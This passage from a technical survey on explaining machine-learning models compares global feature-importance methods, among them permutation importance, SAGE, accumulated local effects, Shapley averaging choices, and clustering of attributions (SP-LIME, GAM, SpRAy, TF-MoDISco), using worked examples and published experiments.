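These percentages show that both inputs matter equally and that their effects do not simply add up, but they do not identify the rule. The maximum has the same indices as the minimum, since max(x1, x2) = 1 - min(1 - x1, 1 - x2) and 1 - x1 is also uniform between 0 and 1. A full decomposition has 2ⁿ parts for n features, or over a billion for 30 features, so analysts usually compute only the single-feature parts, the pairs and the totals.

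A feature's own effect can differ greatly from its total effect. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) decomposed a boosted-decision-tree model of California house prices. Median income had almost no effect of its own but a strong total effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. Its partial dependence plot would have been nearly flat.

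### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the rise in a network's average error when the analyst shuffles one feature's values. Calculating it requires the correct answers as well as the inputs.

If the correct answer is min(x1, x2) and the network computes it perfectly, its squared error is 0, and shuffling either input raises it to 1/15. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) proved in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that, for a perfect model and squared error, permutation importance is twice the feature's total index, measured in units of variance rather than as a percentage. The total for x1 is 1/45 + 1/90 = 1/30, and twice that is 1/15. The doubling occurs because shuffling compares the output at two independent values of x1, and the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance.

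As a result, the error from shuffling an input can be surprisingly large. With one input shuffled, the network's error is 1/15, which is more than the 1/18 it would get by ignoring both inputs and always answering 1/3. The error is larger because the network uses the shuffled value as if it were correct.

Measures based on accuracy can also miss a dependence. Suppose the correct answer were x1 alone, but the network still computed the minimum. The error would be 1/12 both before and after shuffling x2, because x2 is independent of x1. The permutation importance of x2 would be 0, although the network depends on x2 as much as before.

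### SAGE

Permutation importance tests each feature while all the others are available. Another approach gives the model one feature at a time and measures how well it predicts. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) introduced in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, covers both situations and everything in between. It applies Shapley values to the predictive power of a set of features S:

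v(S) = error of the average prediction - error when only the features in S are known

When features are missing, SAGE uses the network's average output over their possible values, as SHAP does. The SAGE values add up to the network's total predictive power.

For the minimum, the error is 1/18 when neither input is known, 1/30 when only x1 is known, and 0 when both are known. Learning x1 therefore reduces the error by 1/45 if it comes first and by 1/30 if it comes second, and its SAGE value is the average of the two, 1/36. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) treats the value of a feature alone, its value once all the others are known, and its average value over all orders as three separate measures of importance.

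The two SAGE values add up to 1/18, but they do not show the interaction. Any function that is symmetric in the two inputs and has the same variance would give each input a value of 1/36, with or without an interaction.

SAGE values can be negative, which is useful for finding faults. If the correct answer were x1 and the network computed the minimum, x2 would have a SAGE value of -1/36, because using x2 makes the predictions worse on average.

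The software estimates the values by sampling. It picks a random case and a random order of features, starts from the average prediction and reveals the case's features one at a time in that order. At each step it fills in the missing features with values from other cases, averages the resulting outputs and credits the new feature with the drop in error. It repeats this until the uncertainty is small, for example 1 percent of the range of the estimated values. Covert and colleagues found that computing the same values by explaining every case with SHAP takes between a hundred and ten thousand times as many runs of the model.

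They tested SAGE on data about bank marketing, bicycle hire, credit quality, breast cancer genes and handwritten digits. Only the digit classifier was a neural network; the other models were boosted decision trees and, for the genes, a logistic regression. They compared SAGE with permutation importance, replacing a feature with its mean, retraining without the feature (ablation), and training a model on that feature alone. For each dataset, they drew several thousand sets of features, trained a new model on each set, and checked how well the summed importance of the set's features predicted the new model's performance. The table shows the correlations.

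| Method | Bank | Bicycles | Credit | Genes | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 0.994 | 0.982 | 0.957 | 0.861 | 0.487 |
| Permutation importance | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.957 | 0.858 | 0.486 |
| Replacing with the mean | – | 0.980 | – | 0.849 | 0.482 |
| Ablation | 0.978 | 0.965 | 0.262 | -0.037 | -0.454 |
| Single-feature models | 0.967 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.872 | 0.487 |

SAGE was best or nearly best everywhere, but its lead over permutation importance was tiny. Ablation failed on the digits because removing one pixel barely affects a retrained network, which can use the neighbouring pixels instead. SAGE did better in a second test on the digits, where networks trained only on its highest-ranked pixels were the most accurate. Models trained on single pixels were best at finding pixels that were safe to discard.

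Both tests trained new models, so they show which features carry useful information, but only indirectly how the original network used them. In another experiment, Covert and colleagues examined an existing model more directly by corrupting one feature of the bank data at a time, for example by adding 1 to the month or giving call durations in seconds instead of minutes. The model's accuracy fell, and comparing SAGE values before and after identified the corrupted feature.

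### What the measures have in common

Fumagalli and colleagues show that most of these methods differ in only three choices: whether to explain the variation in the output or the model's accuracy, how to fill in missing features, and how much of each interaction to credit to a feature. When the minimum is both the model's output and the correct answer, the first choice makes no difference. Leaving out the interaction gives x1 an importance of 1/45, sharing it equally gives 1/36, and counting all of it gives 1/30. Permutation importance also counts the whole interaction, but its value is twice as large because it computes the error for each shuffled input separately instead of averaging the outputs first.

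The scheme also makes it easier to compare how much computation each measure needs. Leaving out interactions, or counting them in full, requires only two values of v per feature, whereas exact Shapley values require all 2ⁿ. Each value of v is an average over many runs of the network. Fumagalli and colleagues cite a 2025 method for estimating these averages from a compressed version of the data. This matters most for large networks, because each run takes a lot of computation.

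### Correlated inputs

In most real data, the features are correlated, so changing one while leaving the others alone can create cases that never appeared in the training data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a dataset that records sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column produces records of pregnant men.

Suppose x1 and x2 are always nearly equal, and each is equally likely to be slightly larger. The minimum is then very close to x1 on real cases. But the partial dependence of x1 is still x1 - x1²/2, which reaches only 1/2 at x1 = 1, because it averages over combinations such as (1, 0.1) that never occur.

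One possible remedy is to average only over cases whose actual value of x1 is close to the value in question, but this attributes the effect of x2 to x1. The resulting line has slope 1, which is how the output changes when both inputs rise together. The line for x1 would be the same if the network computed x2 alone.

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid both problems. The analyst cuts the range of feature j into K intervals and takes the n_k cases that fall in interval k. In each of these cases, the analyst moves feature j to the top of the interval and then to the bottom, and records the difference in output. Averaging the differences gives the feature's local effect, and adding up the local effects gives the curve:

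ALE_j(x) = sum over intervals k up to x of (1/n_k) × sum over cases i in interval k of [f(z_k, others_i) - f(z_(k-1), others_i)]

where z_k and z_(k-1) are the ends of interval k, and others_i stands for the other features of case i. A constant then centres the curve on 0. Because feature j moves only a short distance, the altered cases remain close to real ones, and because the other features stay the same within each difference, their own effects cancel out.

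For the minimum of independent inputs, ALE gives the same curve as partial dependence, apart from a constant. When the inputs are nearly equal, a small rise in x1 raises the output in half of the cases, so the ALE curve has a slope of 1/2. The importance numbers also differ from those for independent inputs.

| Measure for x1 | Independent inputs | Nearly equal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | x1 - x1²/2 | x1 - x1²/2 |
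| Average over cases with similar x1 | x1 - x1²/2 | x1 |
| ALE, before centring | x1 - x1²/2 | x1/2 |
| Permutation importance | 1/15 | 1/12 |
| Permutation among similar cases only | 1/15 | 0 |
| SAGE | 1/36 | 1/24 |

The network computes the same function in both columns. In the second column, the permutation importance of x1 is 1/12 if x1 can take any value and 0 if it can take only values that are realistic given x2. The 0 is correct in the sense that x1 adds nothing to what x2 provides. But x2 also adds nothing to what x1 provides, so an analyst who removed every feature with an importance of 0 would remove both. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling correlated features together as a check, and then retraining.

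So far the network has computed the minimum everywhere, but a trained network may not. A network trained only on nearly equal inputs could learn to output x1, x2 or the minimum with almost the same accuracy. The permutation importance of x2 would then be 0, 1/6 or 1/12 respectively. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) proposes reporting the full range of a feature's importance across models that predict about equally well.

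Apley's experiment with neural networks shows how extrapolating beyond the training data can distort partial dependence curves. The networks learned x1 + x2² from 200 noisy cases whose inputs lay close to the line x2 = x1, and their accuracy in cross-validation was close to the theoretical limit. In 50 repetitions, the ALE curves were always close to the true effects, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. ALE also needs less computation. For each feature, it runs the network twice per case, while partial dependence runs it once per case for every point on the curve. With 50 points per feature, partial dependence takes 25 times as many runs for single features and 625 times as many for pairs.

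Hooker and Mentch found similar problems with permutation importance. They generated 2,000 cases with ten features, where the answer was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had a coefficient of 1. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance ranked them above features 3 to 5 for neural networks and random forests, and often above feature 9, whose coefficient was 1.2. For a linear regression, the ranking stayed correct. Shuffling is therefore harmless, even with strongly correlated features, if the model's predictions remain sensible for inputs far from the data. The neural networks' predictions for such inputs did not, and they varied widely from one network to the next.

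Borgonovo and colleagues repeated this experiment with different software and found less distortion. Only the random forest overrated the correlated features. The neural network's importance scores stayed close to those for independent features, so the amount of distortion seems to depend on how the network is built and trained.

They also proposed a way to shuffle features without creating unrealistic cases. It converts each feature to a normal distribution, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the part that the prediction misses, and converts the result back. The new cases exactly follow the original distribution if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the converted features follow a joint normal distribution.

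The difference was large for a linear regression with interaction terms that predicted Boston house prices. The model explained 92 percent of the variance in the test data. Ordinary permutation gave the share of land zoned for large plots an importance of about 220, although the total variance of the prices was 84. Restricted shuffling reduced it to 0.72. For a neural network on the same data, the two methods broadly agreed on which features mattered most, but ordinary permutation gave highway access about four times the importance that restricted shuffling did.

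### Marginal or conditional averaging?

The same problem arises when SAGE and other methods based on Shapley values fill in missing features. Marginal (or interventional) averaging draws the missing values from the dataset regardless of the known ones. Conditional (or observational) averaging draws them only from cases that match the known values, as in the original definition of SHAP. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional averaging, but their software uses marginal averaging because the conditional distribution is hard to estimate.

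*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that marginal averaging is correct in principle, not just a convenient approximation. In its example, the function is f(x1, x2) = x1, and the inputs are either both 0 or both 1. At (1, 1), the output is 1/2 above average. Conditional averaging gives each input a Shapley value of 1/4, although the function does not depend on x2. Marginal averaging gives 1/2 to x1 and 0 to x2.

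They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, regardless of how the quantities they represent are related in the world. To find the effect of one input, the analyst sets it to a value and leaves the others alone. This breaks any link between that input and the others, so the others should keep their usual distribution.

Critics object to marginal averaging because it uses the network's output for impossible inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an attack in which researchers manipulated a model's explanations by retraining it to change its output only on unrealistic inputs. Such inputs can also distort explanations without an attack. In the Boston regression, Borgonovo and colleagues found a house with a predicted price of 6 (thousand dollars) for which SHAP gave the property tax rate a contribution of 448. The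 calculation included predictions as low as -1,000.

Averages over a dataset can also be misleading. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) computed each feature's share of a model's accuracy on data about abalone, a kind of shellfish. The data included four measurements of weight and three of length, which are so closely correlated that most combinations of values never occur. With marginal averaging, one feature had a large negative share, although the researchers expected shares to be positive.

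Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on what the analyst wants to know. In the first of two examples, they used a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each kind of Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking included features that the model barely used.

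In the second example, the goal was to learn about biology. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional averaging spread the credit over the group and found more of the 40 genes. Switching to a linear model that spreads weight over correlated genes also addressed the problem, without conditional averaging.

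Marginal averaging better describes how a network depends on its inputs, because it gives a value of 0 to any feature the network does not use. Conditional averaging describes the network and the data together, which can help find indirect discrimination. When Chen and colleagues left body mass index out of a mortality model, conditional averaging still gave it some importance through correlated features. A bank could look for stand-ins for a protected characteristic in the same way, though simpler correlation checks might be enough.

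Later research has mostly clarified this division or looked for a compromise. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) concludes that the marginal and conditional versions of SAGE answer such different questions that comparing their values directly is "not meaningful". In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics keep the causal approach but evaluate the model only on realistic inputs, which requires a way to decide which inputs are realistic. Ease of understanding may also matter. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts found explanations clearest when the method drew every missing feature independently of all the others, which creates even more unrealistic inputs than ordinary marginal averaging.

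### Images and text

On the digits, SAGE correctly gave high importance to the central region, where permutation importance was noisy and often negative. SAGE worked partly because every digit is centred and about the same size, so a pixel in the middle has a similar role in most images. In ordinary photographs, a pixel's role varies from one image to the next.

Grouping pixels into patches makes the computation practical. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, so permutation importance over 1,000 photographs would take about 49,000 runs of the network instead of 150 million. But a patch, like a pixel, has no fixed meaning, so its average importance still reveals little about what the network has learned to recognise.

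For this reason, researchers often use the same mathematics to explain one photograph at a time. In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) black out random sets of patches, run the network on each altered image, and measure how strongly the output depends on whether each patch is visible. Sobol indices can measure this, but an efficient design for d patches needs d + 2 runs for each sample. Novello and colleagues instead use the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which is 0 only if two quantities are independent and can be calculated for every patch from the same runs. Their method was about as faithful to the network as the best earlier methods that do not need access to its interior, and up to eight times faster. It can also find pairs of patches that matter only together. Because the averages are over altered versions of a single photograph, the result is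 a sample-aware explanation.

Hiding patches also creates unrealistic inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* gives the example of a classifier that tends to label images with many random black pixels as dogs. An explanation of a real dog photograph could then depend heavily on how the classifier responds to black pixels.

Words are a more natural unit for text, but their effects depend on the sentence. Fumagalli and colleagues examined how a language model trained to rate film reviews scored "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" lowered the score on its own, though its contribution was positive once they included its interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". An average over many reviews would mix such cases.

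Dataset-level measures could use concepts such as stripes instead of pixels or words. An analyst could label each photograph as striped or not and calculate how much of the variance in the network's "zebra" score the label explains. But photographs with stripes may also tend to contain grassland, so the result could reflect the background. To separate the effect of stripes from that of the background, the analyst would have to add stripes to some photographs and remove them from others, and the edited images might be as unlike the network's training data as a shuffled table.

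## Can many single-prediction explanations be combined into a description of the model?

An analyst can run Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT on every case in a dataset. Each case's attributions sum to the difference between the model's output on that case and its output at the baseline, so the full collection, together with the baseline output, determines the model's output on every case. But 10,000 cases with 35 features each produce 350,000 numbers, and any summary short enough to read has to leave out most of them.

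### What averaging loses

The simplest summary is each feature's average attribution. For min(x1, x2) with the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, so the attribution is (x1, 0) when x1 is smaller and (0, x2) when x2 is. For a given x1, the probability that x2 is larger is 1 - x1. The average credit for x1 is therefore

∫ x1 (1 - x1) dx1 = 1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6, with x1 running from 0 to 1

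and by symmetry x2 also averages 1/6.

The linear model (x1 + x2)/3 has the attribution (x1/3, x2/3). Each input averages 1/2, so the average attribution is again (1/6, 1/6). The averages therefore can't distinguish this model, which adds its inputs, from the one that switches between them, even though at (0, 1) this model outputs 1/3 and the other outputs 0.

Averages of heatmaps have the same weakness. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that recognises some ships by their sails and others by the bow or the wheelhouse. The average heatmap for ships highlights only the centre of the picture.

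Grouping similar attributions before summarising them can preserve these differences. Suppose the analyst divides each attribution by the sum of its absolute values, leaving only the shares. For the minimum, half of the cases then have the attribution (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), and any sensible clustering algorithm will separate them. For the linear model, the share of x1 is x1/(x1 + x2), which varies continuously between 0 and 1 and is most often near 1/2, so the cases do not form separate groups.

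To infer the rule from the groups, the analyst also has to check which cases are in each one, because the minimum and maximum of x1 and x2 produce the same two groups in the same proportions. In the (1, 0) group, x1 is always the smaller input for the minimum and the larger input for the maximum.

The result also depends on the attribution method. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule gives normalised attributions of (0.5, 0.5) for the minimum at every input, so all the explanations fall into one group. Splitting the credit can be useful for explaining a single prediction, but it removes the variation across predictions that would have revealed the switch.

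### Choosing representative cases

One way to shorten the collection is to show a few well-chosen explanations in full. SP-LIME, a method from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, does this for a user who is willing to read B explanations. LIME first explains every case with a small linear model, whose weights go into a table W with one row per case and one column per feature, such as a word. Each feature j then gets an overall importance

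I_j = √(|W_1j| + |W_2j| + … + |W_nj|)

and a set of cases V gets a coverage score

c(V) = sum of I_j over every feature j that has a non-zero weight in at least one case in V

A second explanation that uses the same words as the first adds nothing to the score, so the method tends to pick cases whose explanations use different words. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the case that raises the score most until it has B cases. The resulting set always achieves at least 1 - 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the best possible coverage.

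If the table held Integrated Gradients attributions for the minimum, each case would cover only one input. With B = 2, the procedure would pick one case from each group, which is what a reader needs to see. For the linear model, a single case would cover both inputs.

A text classifier in the paper illustrates why a user might want several explanations. It separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts, but only 57 percent on websites about the same subjects. It relied partly on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 percent of the training posts, almost always those about atheism. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the posts (88.6 percent) but higher on the websites (69 percent), so a user who compared only the accuracy on posts would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the websites.

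The researchers tested SP-LIME on this kind of choice with a simulated user. They added ten artificial words to product reviews so that the words predicted the label in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracy was almost equal but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 percentage points. The simulated user distrusted any artificial word that appeared in the explanations and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on distrusted words. Over 800 runs, SP-LIME led to the better forest more often than LIME with randomly chosen cases, especially when the user saw only a few explanations. However, the simulated user recognised every artificial word, which a real user could not do with an unfamiliar dataset.

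SP-LIME also ignores the sign of a weight, so once a word has appeared in one chosen explanation, the method does not count it again, even in a case where the word has the opposite effect. It does not report how many cases resemble each chosen one, either. The paper leaves open how to compute I_j for photographs, whose patches have no fixed meaning.

### Clusters with their shares of the data

Global Attribution Mapping, or GAM, which Ibrahim and colleagues proposed, reports several typical attributions and the share of cases that each describes. The algorithm has three steps:

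1. Take the absolute value of every attribution and divide by the total, so that each case has a list of shares.
2. Measure the distance between every two cases by comparing how they rank the features.
3. Sort the cases into K groups with k-medoids. This algorithm starts from K randomly chosen cases, called medoids, and assigns every other case to the nearest one. In each group, the case with the smallest total distance to the others becomes the new medoid, and the process repeats.

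The final medoids are the typical attributions. The analyst can choose K using the silhouette score, which is high when cases are close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups.

One of the two distances Ibrahim and colleagues recommend is a weighted version of Kendall's tau. It is the sum of w_i × w_j over every pair of features i and j that two attributions rank in opposite orders, where w_i is feature i's share in one attribution multiplied by its share in the other. Disagreements about unimportant features therefore add little to the distance.

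This formula fails on the running example. Between (1, 0) and (0, 1), both weights are 1 × 0 = 0, so the distance is 0 and GAM would treat the two opposite attributions as identical. The other recommended distance, based on Spearman's rho, multiplies the shares in the same way and also gives 0. Shares near zero cause the same problem. The Kendall distance between (0.93, 0.07) and (0.05, 0.95) is only 0.003, compared with 0.058 between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), even though the first pair differs much more. Summing the absolute differences between the shares would avoid this, since it puts the minimum's two groups at a distance of 2.

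Ibrahim and colleagues tested GAM on artificial data with two features, A and B. Only A predicted the class in half of the cases, and only B did in the other half. A small network learned the task with 99 percent accuracy, and the researchers used LIME to explain its predictions for 2,000 test cases. GAM sorted these explanations into a group of 953 cases, in which A had a 0.93 share of the importance, and a group of 1,047, in which B had a 0.95 share. The group sizes were close to the expected 1,000 each. When A predicted the class in three quarters of the cases, the groups had 1,436 and 564 cases.

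When the researchers used Integrated Gradients instead of LIME on the balanced data, the groups were very different, with 610 cases for A and 1,390 for B. According to the paper's appendix, the group sizes varied greatly with the baseline, as did the feature shares when DeepLIFT was used. The researchers looked for a baseline with a neutral prediction, but this dataset has no natural one. An analyst who did not already know the answer would have had no reason to prefer the LIME groups.

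On real data, the groups were less distinct. A network learned to separate poisonous from edible mushrooms, and GAM divided 1,000 DeepLIFT explanations into three groups. Spore print colour was the most important feature for 54 percent of the mushrooms, and odour for the rest, but on average the groups shared eight of their ten most important features.

Two small user studies tested GAM. In the first, 55 crowd workers saw a GAM bar chart for a credit model and had to remove the three least important of ten unnamed features. In 94 percent of cases they picked the three that were pure noise, though a chart of average importance would probably have worked as well. In the second, 55 credit-modelling practitioners split almost evenly between preferring GAM, preferring SP-LIME and having no preference.

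### Grouping heatmaps to find shortcuts

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) clusters heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues designed it to find cases where a model gets the right answer for the wrong reason. They call this Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

The analyst uses layer-wise relevance propagation to compute a heatmap for every image in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, and groups them by spectral clustering. Spectral clustering links each heatmap to the most similar ones and computes the eigenvalues of a matrix describing these links. If the heatmaps fell into four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups are loosely linked, so the analyst looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump, called an eigengap. A large eigengap suggests well-separated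 groups, and a person then examines examples from each.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image model that is not a deep network. SpRAy sorted the heatmaps into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings. The other two highlighted a source tag, a small copyright notice in a corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

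The horse pictures show that SpRAy can recover a known fault, since people had already noticed the tag by looking at individual heatmaps. The aeroplane pictures are better evidence that it can find new faults. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of a deep network by hand and noticed nothing odd about aeroplanes. SpRAy revealed a group of aeroplane pictures that the network recognised by the padding added at the edges to make them square. The padding was usually plain blue, like the sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

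In the horse result, SpRAy split the pictures with the tag into two groups, one portrait and one landscape, because it compares heatmaps position by position. It can therefore split one strategy into several groups when the same object appears in different places. It could also merge two strategies that rely on the same part of the picture. This is probably why it works best for artefacts with a fixed position, such as tags and borders.

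*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) makes the groups easier to inspect by feeding an intermediate result of the clustering into software that draws a two-dimensional map, where groups of pictures appear as separate clouds. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested SpRAy on handwritten digits after colouring half of the zeros red. The zeros formed two clear groups, one that the model classified by colour and one by shape.

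### From DNA scores to motifs

Researchers have gone furthest in combining attributions in genomics, partly because the concepts there are short DNA patterns that recur. A protein that controls genes binds to much the same pattern, or motif, at each site, so an algorithm can cut out the stretches with high attribution scores and align them.

TF-MoDISco combines the attributions for many single predictions into a description of the model. In *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) give two reasons for using attributions instead of the network's first-layer units, each of which responds to a short DNA pattern. A network often spreads one motif over several units, so the units' patterns are partial and redundant. An attribution also combines information from every unit in the network.

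The algorithm starts with a score for each letter of each sequence, typically from DeepLIFT. It also uses hypothetical scores, which estimate what the three absent letters would have contributed at each position. For DeepLIFT, this estimate is the absent letter's multiplier times the difference from reference that letter would have had. If either A or G can support the network's prediction at some position, the hypothetical scores can show this even in a sequence that contains A.

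Next, the algorithm adds up the scores in a sliding window and keeps the windows whose totals are unusually high or low compared with scores from shuffled DNA or a fitted noise distribution. It extends the strongest window slightly on both sides, cuts it out as a "seqlet", discards windows that mostly overlap it, and repeats with the strongest remaining window.

The similarity measure for seqlets uses the minimum and maximum of each pair of scores:

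similarity(v, u) = [sum over i of ± min(|v_i|, |u_i|)] / [sum over i of max(|v_i|, |u_i|)]

with a plus sign where v_i and u_i have the same sign, and a minus sign where they differ. Shrikumar and colleagues compare the scores (-1, -1, -2, 4, -1, -1, -1) with two others. The list (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0) agrees with them in one position, and (-1, -1, -2, 0, -1, -1, -1) agrees in six. Ordinary correlation prefers the list with one match, by 0.98 to 0.87, because large values dominate it. The new measure gives 4/11 and 7/11, so it prefers the list with six matches. This makes it less sensitive to a single noisy peak.

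Comparing every pair of seqlets this way would be slow, so the software first compares them roughly, using the short patterns they contain, and then applies the careful measure only to each seqlet's 500 nearest neighbours. It tries different alignments and also reads one seqlet backwards on the opposite strand of the DNA. A community-detection algorithm then looks for sets of seqlets with more and stronger links to each other than to the rest. Within each set, the software aligns the seqlets and averages their scores to produce a motif. Finally, it splits motifs that contain two distinct patterns, merges near-duplicates and disbands any motif with fewer than 30 seqlets.

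Pampari, Shcherbina and colleagues (2025), in *ChromBPNet*, used TF-MoDISco to find a fault much like the horse tag. They trained networks to predict which stretches of DNA are open, meaning accessible to proteins. One experiment that measures this uses the enzyme Tn5, which inserts markers into open DNA. For each stretch, the network predicted the total number of insertions and how they were distributed along the DNA. The researchers scored 30,000 open regions from one human cell line with DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP, separately for the two predictions, and ran TF-MoDISco on the results. The motifs for the total matched well-known proteins. Several motifs for the distribution matched no known protein, and the most prominent of these resembled the DNA sequences that Tn5 prefers, so the network had partly learned the enzyme's preferences.

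Pampari and colleagues then trained a small network on closed DNA to capture the enzyme's preferences, froze it, and trained a larger one to predict what the small one could not. After this correction, the Tn5 motifs disappeared. The final list for each of five cell lines had between 41 and 60 motifs. That is remarkably short for a model of the whole genome, although the list gives little information about how the motifs combine.

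Researchers still use the method widely, mostly through *tfmodisco-lite*, a rewrite that needs much less memory. As of May 2026, the newest release on piwheels' *modisco-lite* page was version 2.4.0, from June 2025. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements*, published in 2025, ran the method with a limit of one million seqlets and used a second program to locate the resulting motifs in the genome. In 2026, *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* used a simplified method for finding seqlets from the tangermeme software package.

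A list of motifs leaves out their arrangement, and Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, point out that short seqlets cannot capture how motifs work together across a whole region. Their method, SEAM, starts from one sequence and typically makes 100,000 copies, each with about 10 percent of its letters randomly changed. It computes an attribution map for every copy and clusters the complete maps. Comparing the maps position by position makes sense here because the copies are aligned. In one fruit-fly sequence, the clusters showed that changing a single letter turned a motif that increases gene activity into one that represses it. SEAM describes the network only for sequences close to the starting one, so it lies between a sample-aware and a sample-agnostic explanation.

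### Testing a motif in many backgrounds

TF-MoDISco shows which patterns receive high scores, but a score is only a share of one prediction. To find out what a pattern does in general, Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021), in *Global importance analysis*, insert it into many background sequences and measure the average change in the network's output:

I = (1/N) × sum over n of [f(x_n with the pattern inserted) - f(x_n)]

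Like partial dependence, this is an average over altered inputs, and it requires no assumptions about how the letters within a pattern combine. It also works for several patterns at once, so it can detect interactions between them.

The running example shows why it is useful to set two inputs at once. The minimum of x1 and x2 averages 1/3. Setting x1 to 1 in every case raises the average to 1/2, an effect of 1/6, and x2 has the same effect. Setting both to 1 raises the average to 1, an effect of 2/3, which is twice the sum of the separate effects. In the linear model, the separate effects are also 1/6, but the joint effect equals their sum, 1/3.

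| Summary | min(x1, x2) | max(x1, x2) | (x1 + x2)/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Integrated Gradients | (1/6, 1/6) | (1/3, 1/3) | (1/6, 1/6) |
| Groups of normalised attributions | (1, 0) and (0, 1), half each | (1, 0) and (0, 1), half each | No separate groups |
| Effect of setting one input to 1 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Effect of setting both inputs to 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Koo and colleagues studied networks that predict how strongly a protein binds to a piece of RNA, a molecule similar to DNA. They inserted patterns into 1,000 synthetic sequences of 41 letters. For the protein RBFOX1, they tried every possible pattern of six letters, and UGCAUG, which laboratory experiments had already identified as the protein's motif, had the largest effect. Adding a second and third copy raised the prediction by about the same amount each time, unless two copies were too close together. The network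 had therefore learned to roughly add up the effects of the copies, though it could have represented a far more complicated rule.

For another protein, VTS1, context mattered more. RNA can fold back on itself into a hairpin, with a paired stem and an open loop. The VTS1 motif raised the prediction more when the researchers placed it in the loop than in the stem, although the network had been given only RNA sequences, without information about folding. Averaging over random backgrounds would have obscured this difference. The researchers found it because they suspected it and designed backgrounds that fold into hairpins.

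They also found an apparent artefact. In nearly all of the 244 experiments in the dataset, the letters G and C near one end of the sequence raised the prediction, and the researchers could not determine why.

As with partial dependence, unrealistic backgrounds can distort the result. Koo and colleagues obtained consistent results with seven kinds of background, including shuffled sequences and real sequences with weak or strong binding. They attribute this consistency partly to their dataset, which was designed to be diverse, and recommend repeating the comparison on other datasets.

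TF-MoDISco can supply the patterns that global importance analysis tests. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, a 2023 tool for plant DNA, inserts each TF-MoDISco motif at five positions in 1,000 sequences that the protein does not bind. In 2026, *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* clustered motifs from Deep SHAP scores and inserted them into 4,000 shuffled sequences.

Pampari and colleagues used the same combination of methods to study an interaction. TF-MoDISco had found a motif in which the binding sites of two proteins, FOS and TEAD, sit side by side. When the researchers inserted this motif into random backgrounds, its effect was larger than the sum of the two sites' separate effects, as with the minimum. Changing the spacing or orientation of the sites removed the extra effect. The attributions suggested the motif, but the researchers needed the insertions to show that the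 network's response to it isn't additive.

### Baselines, blind spots and sampling

A poor baseline can prevent every method that groups attributions from detecting a switch. For the minimum, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the groups. Where x1 is larger, Integrated Gradients still gives (0, x2). Where x1 is smaller, the line from the baseline starts in the region where x2 determines the output and ends in the region where x1 does, so both inputs get credit. At (0.2, 0.8), for example, the attribution is (-0.3, 0.5). After normalising, x2 has at least half of the credit at every input. An analyst would conclude that x2 is always the more important feature, although the function treats the two inputs identically.

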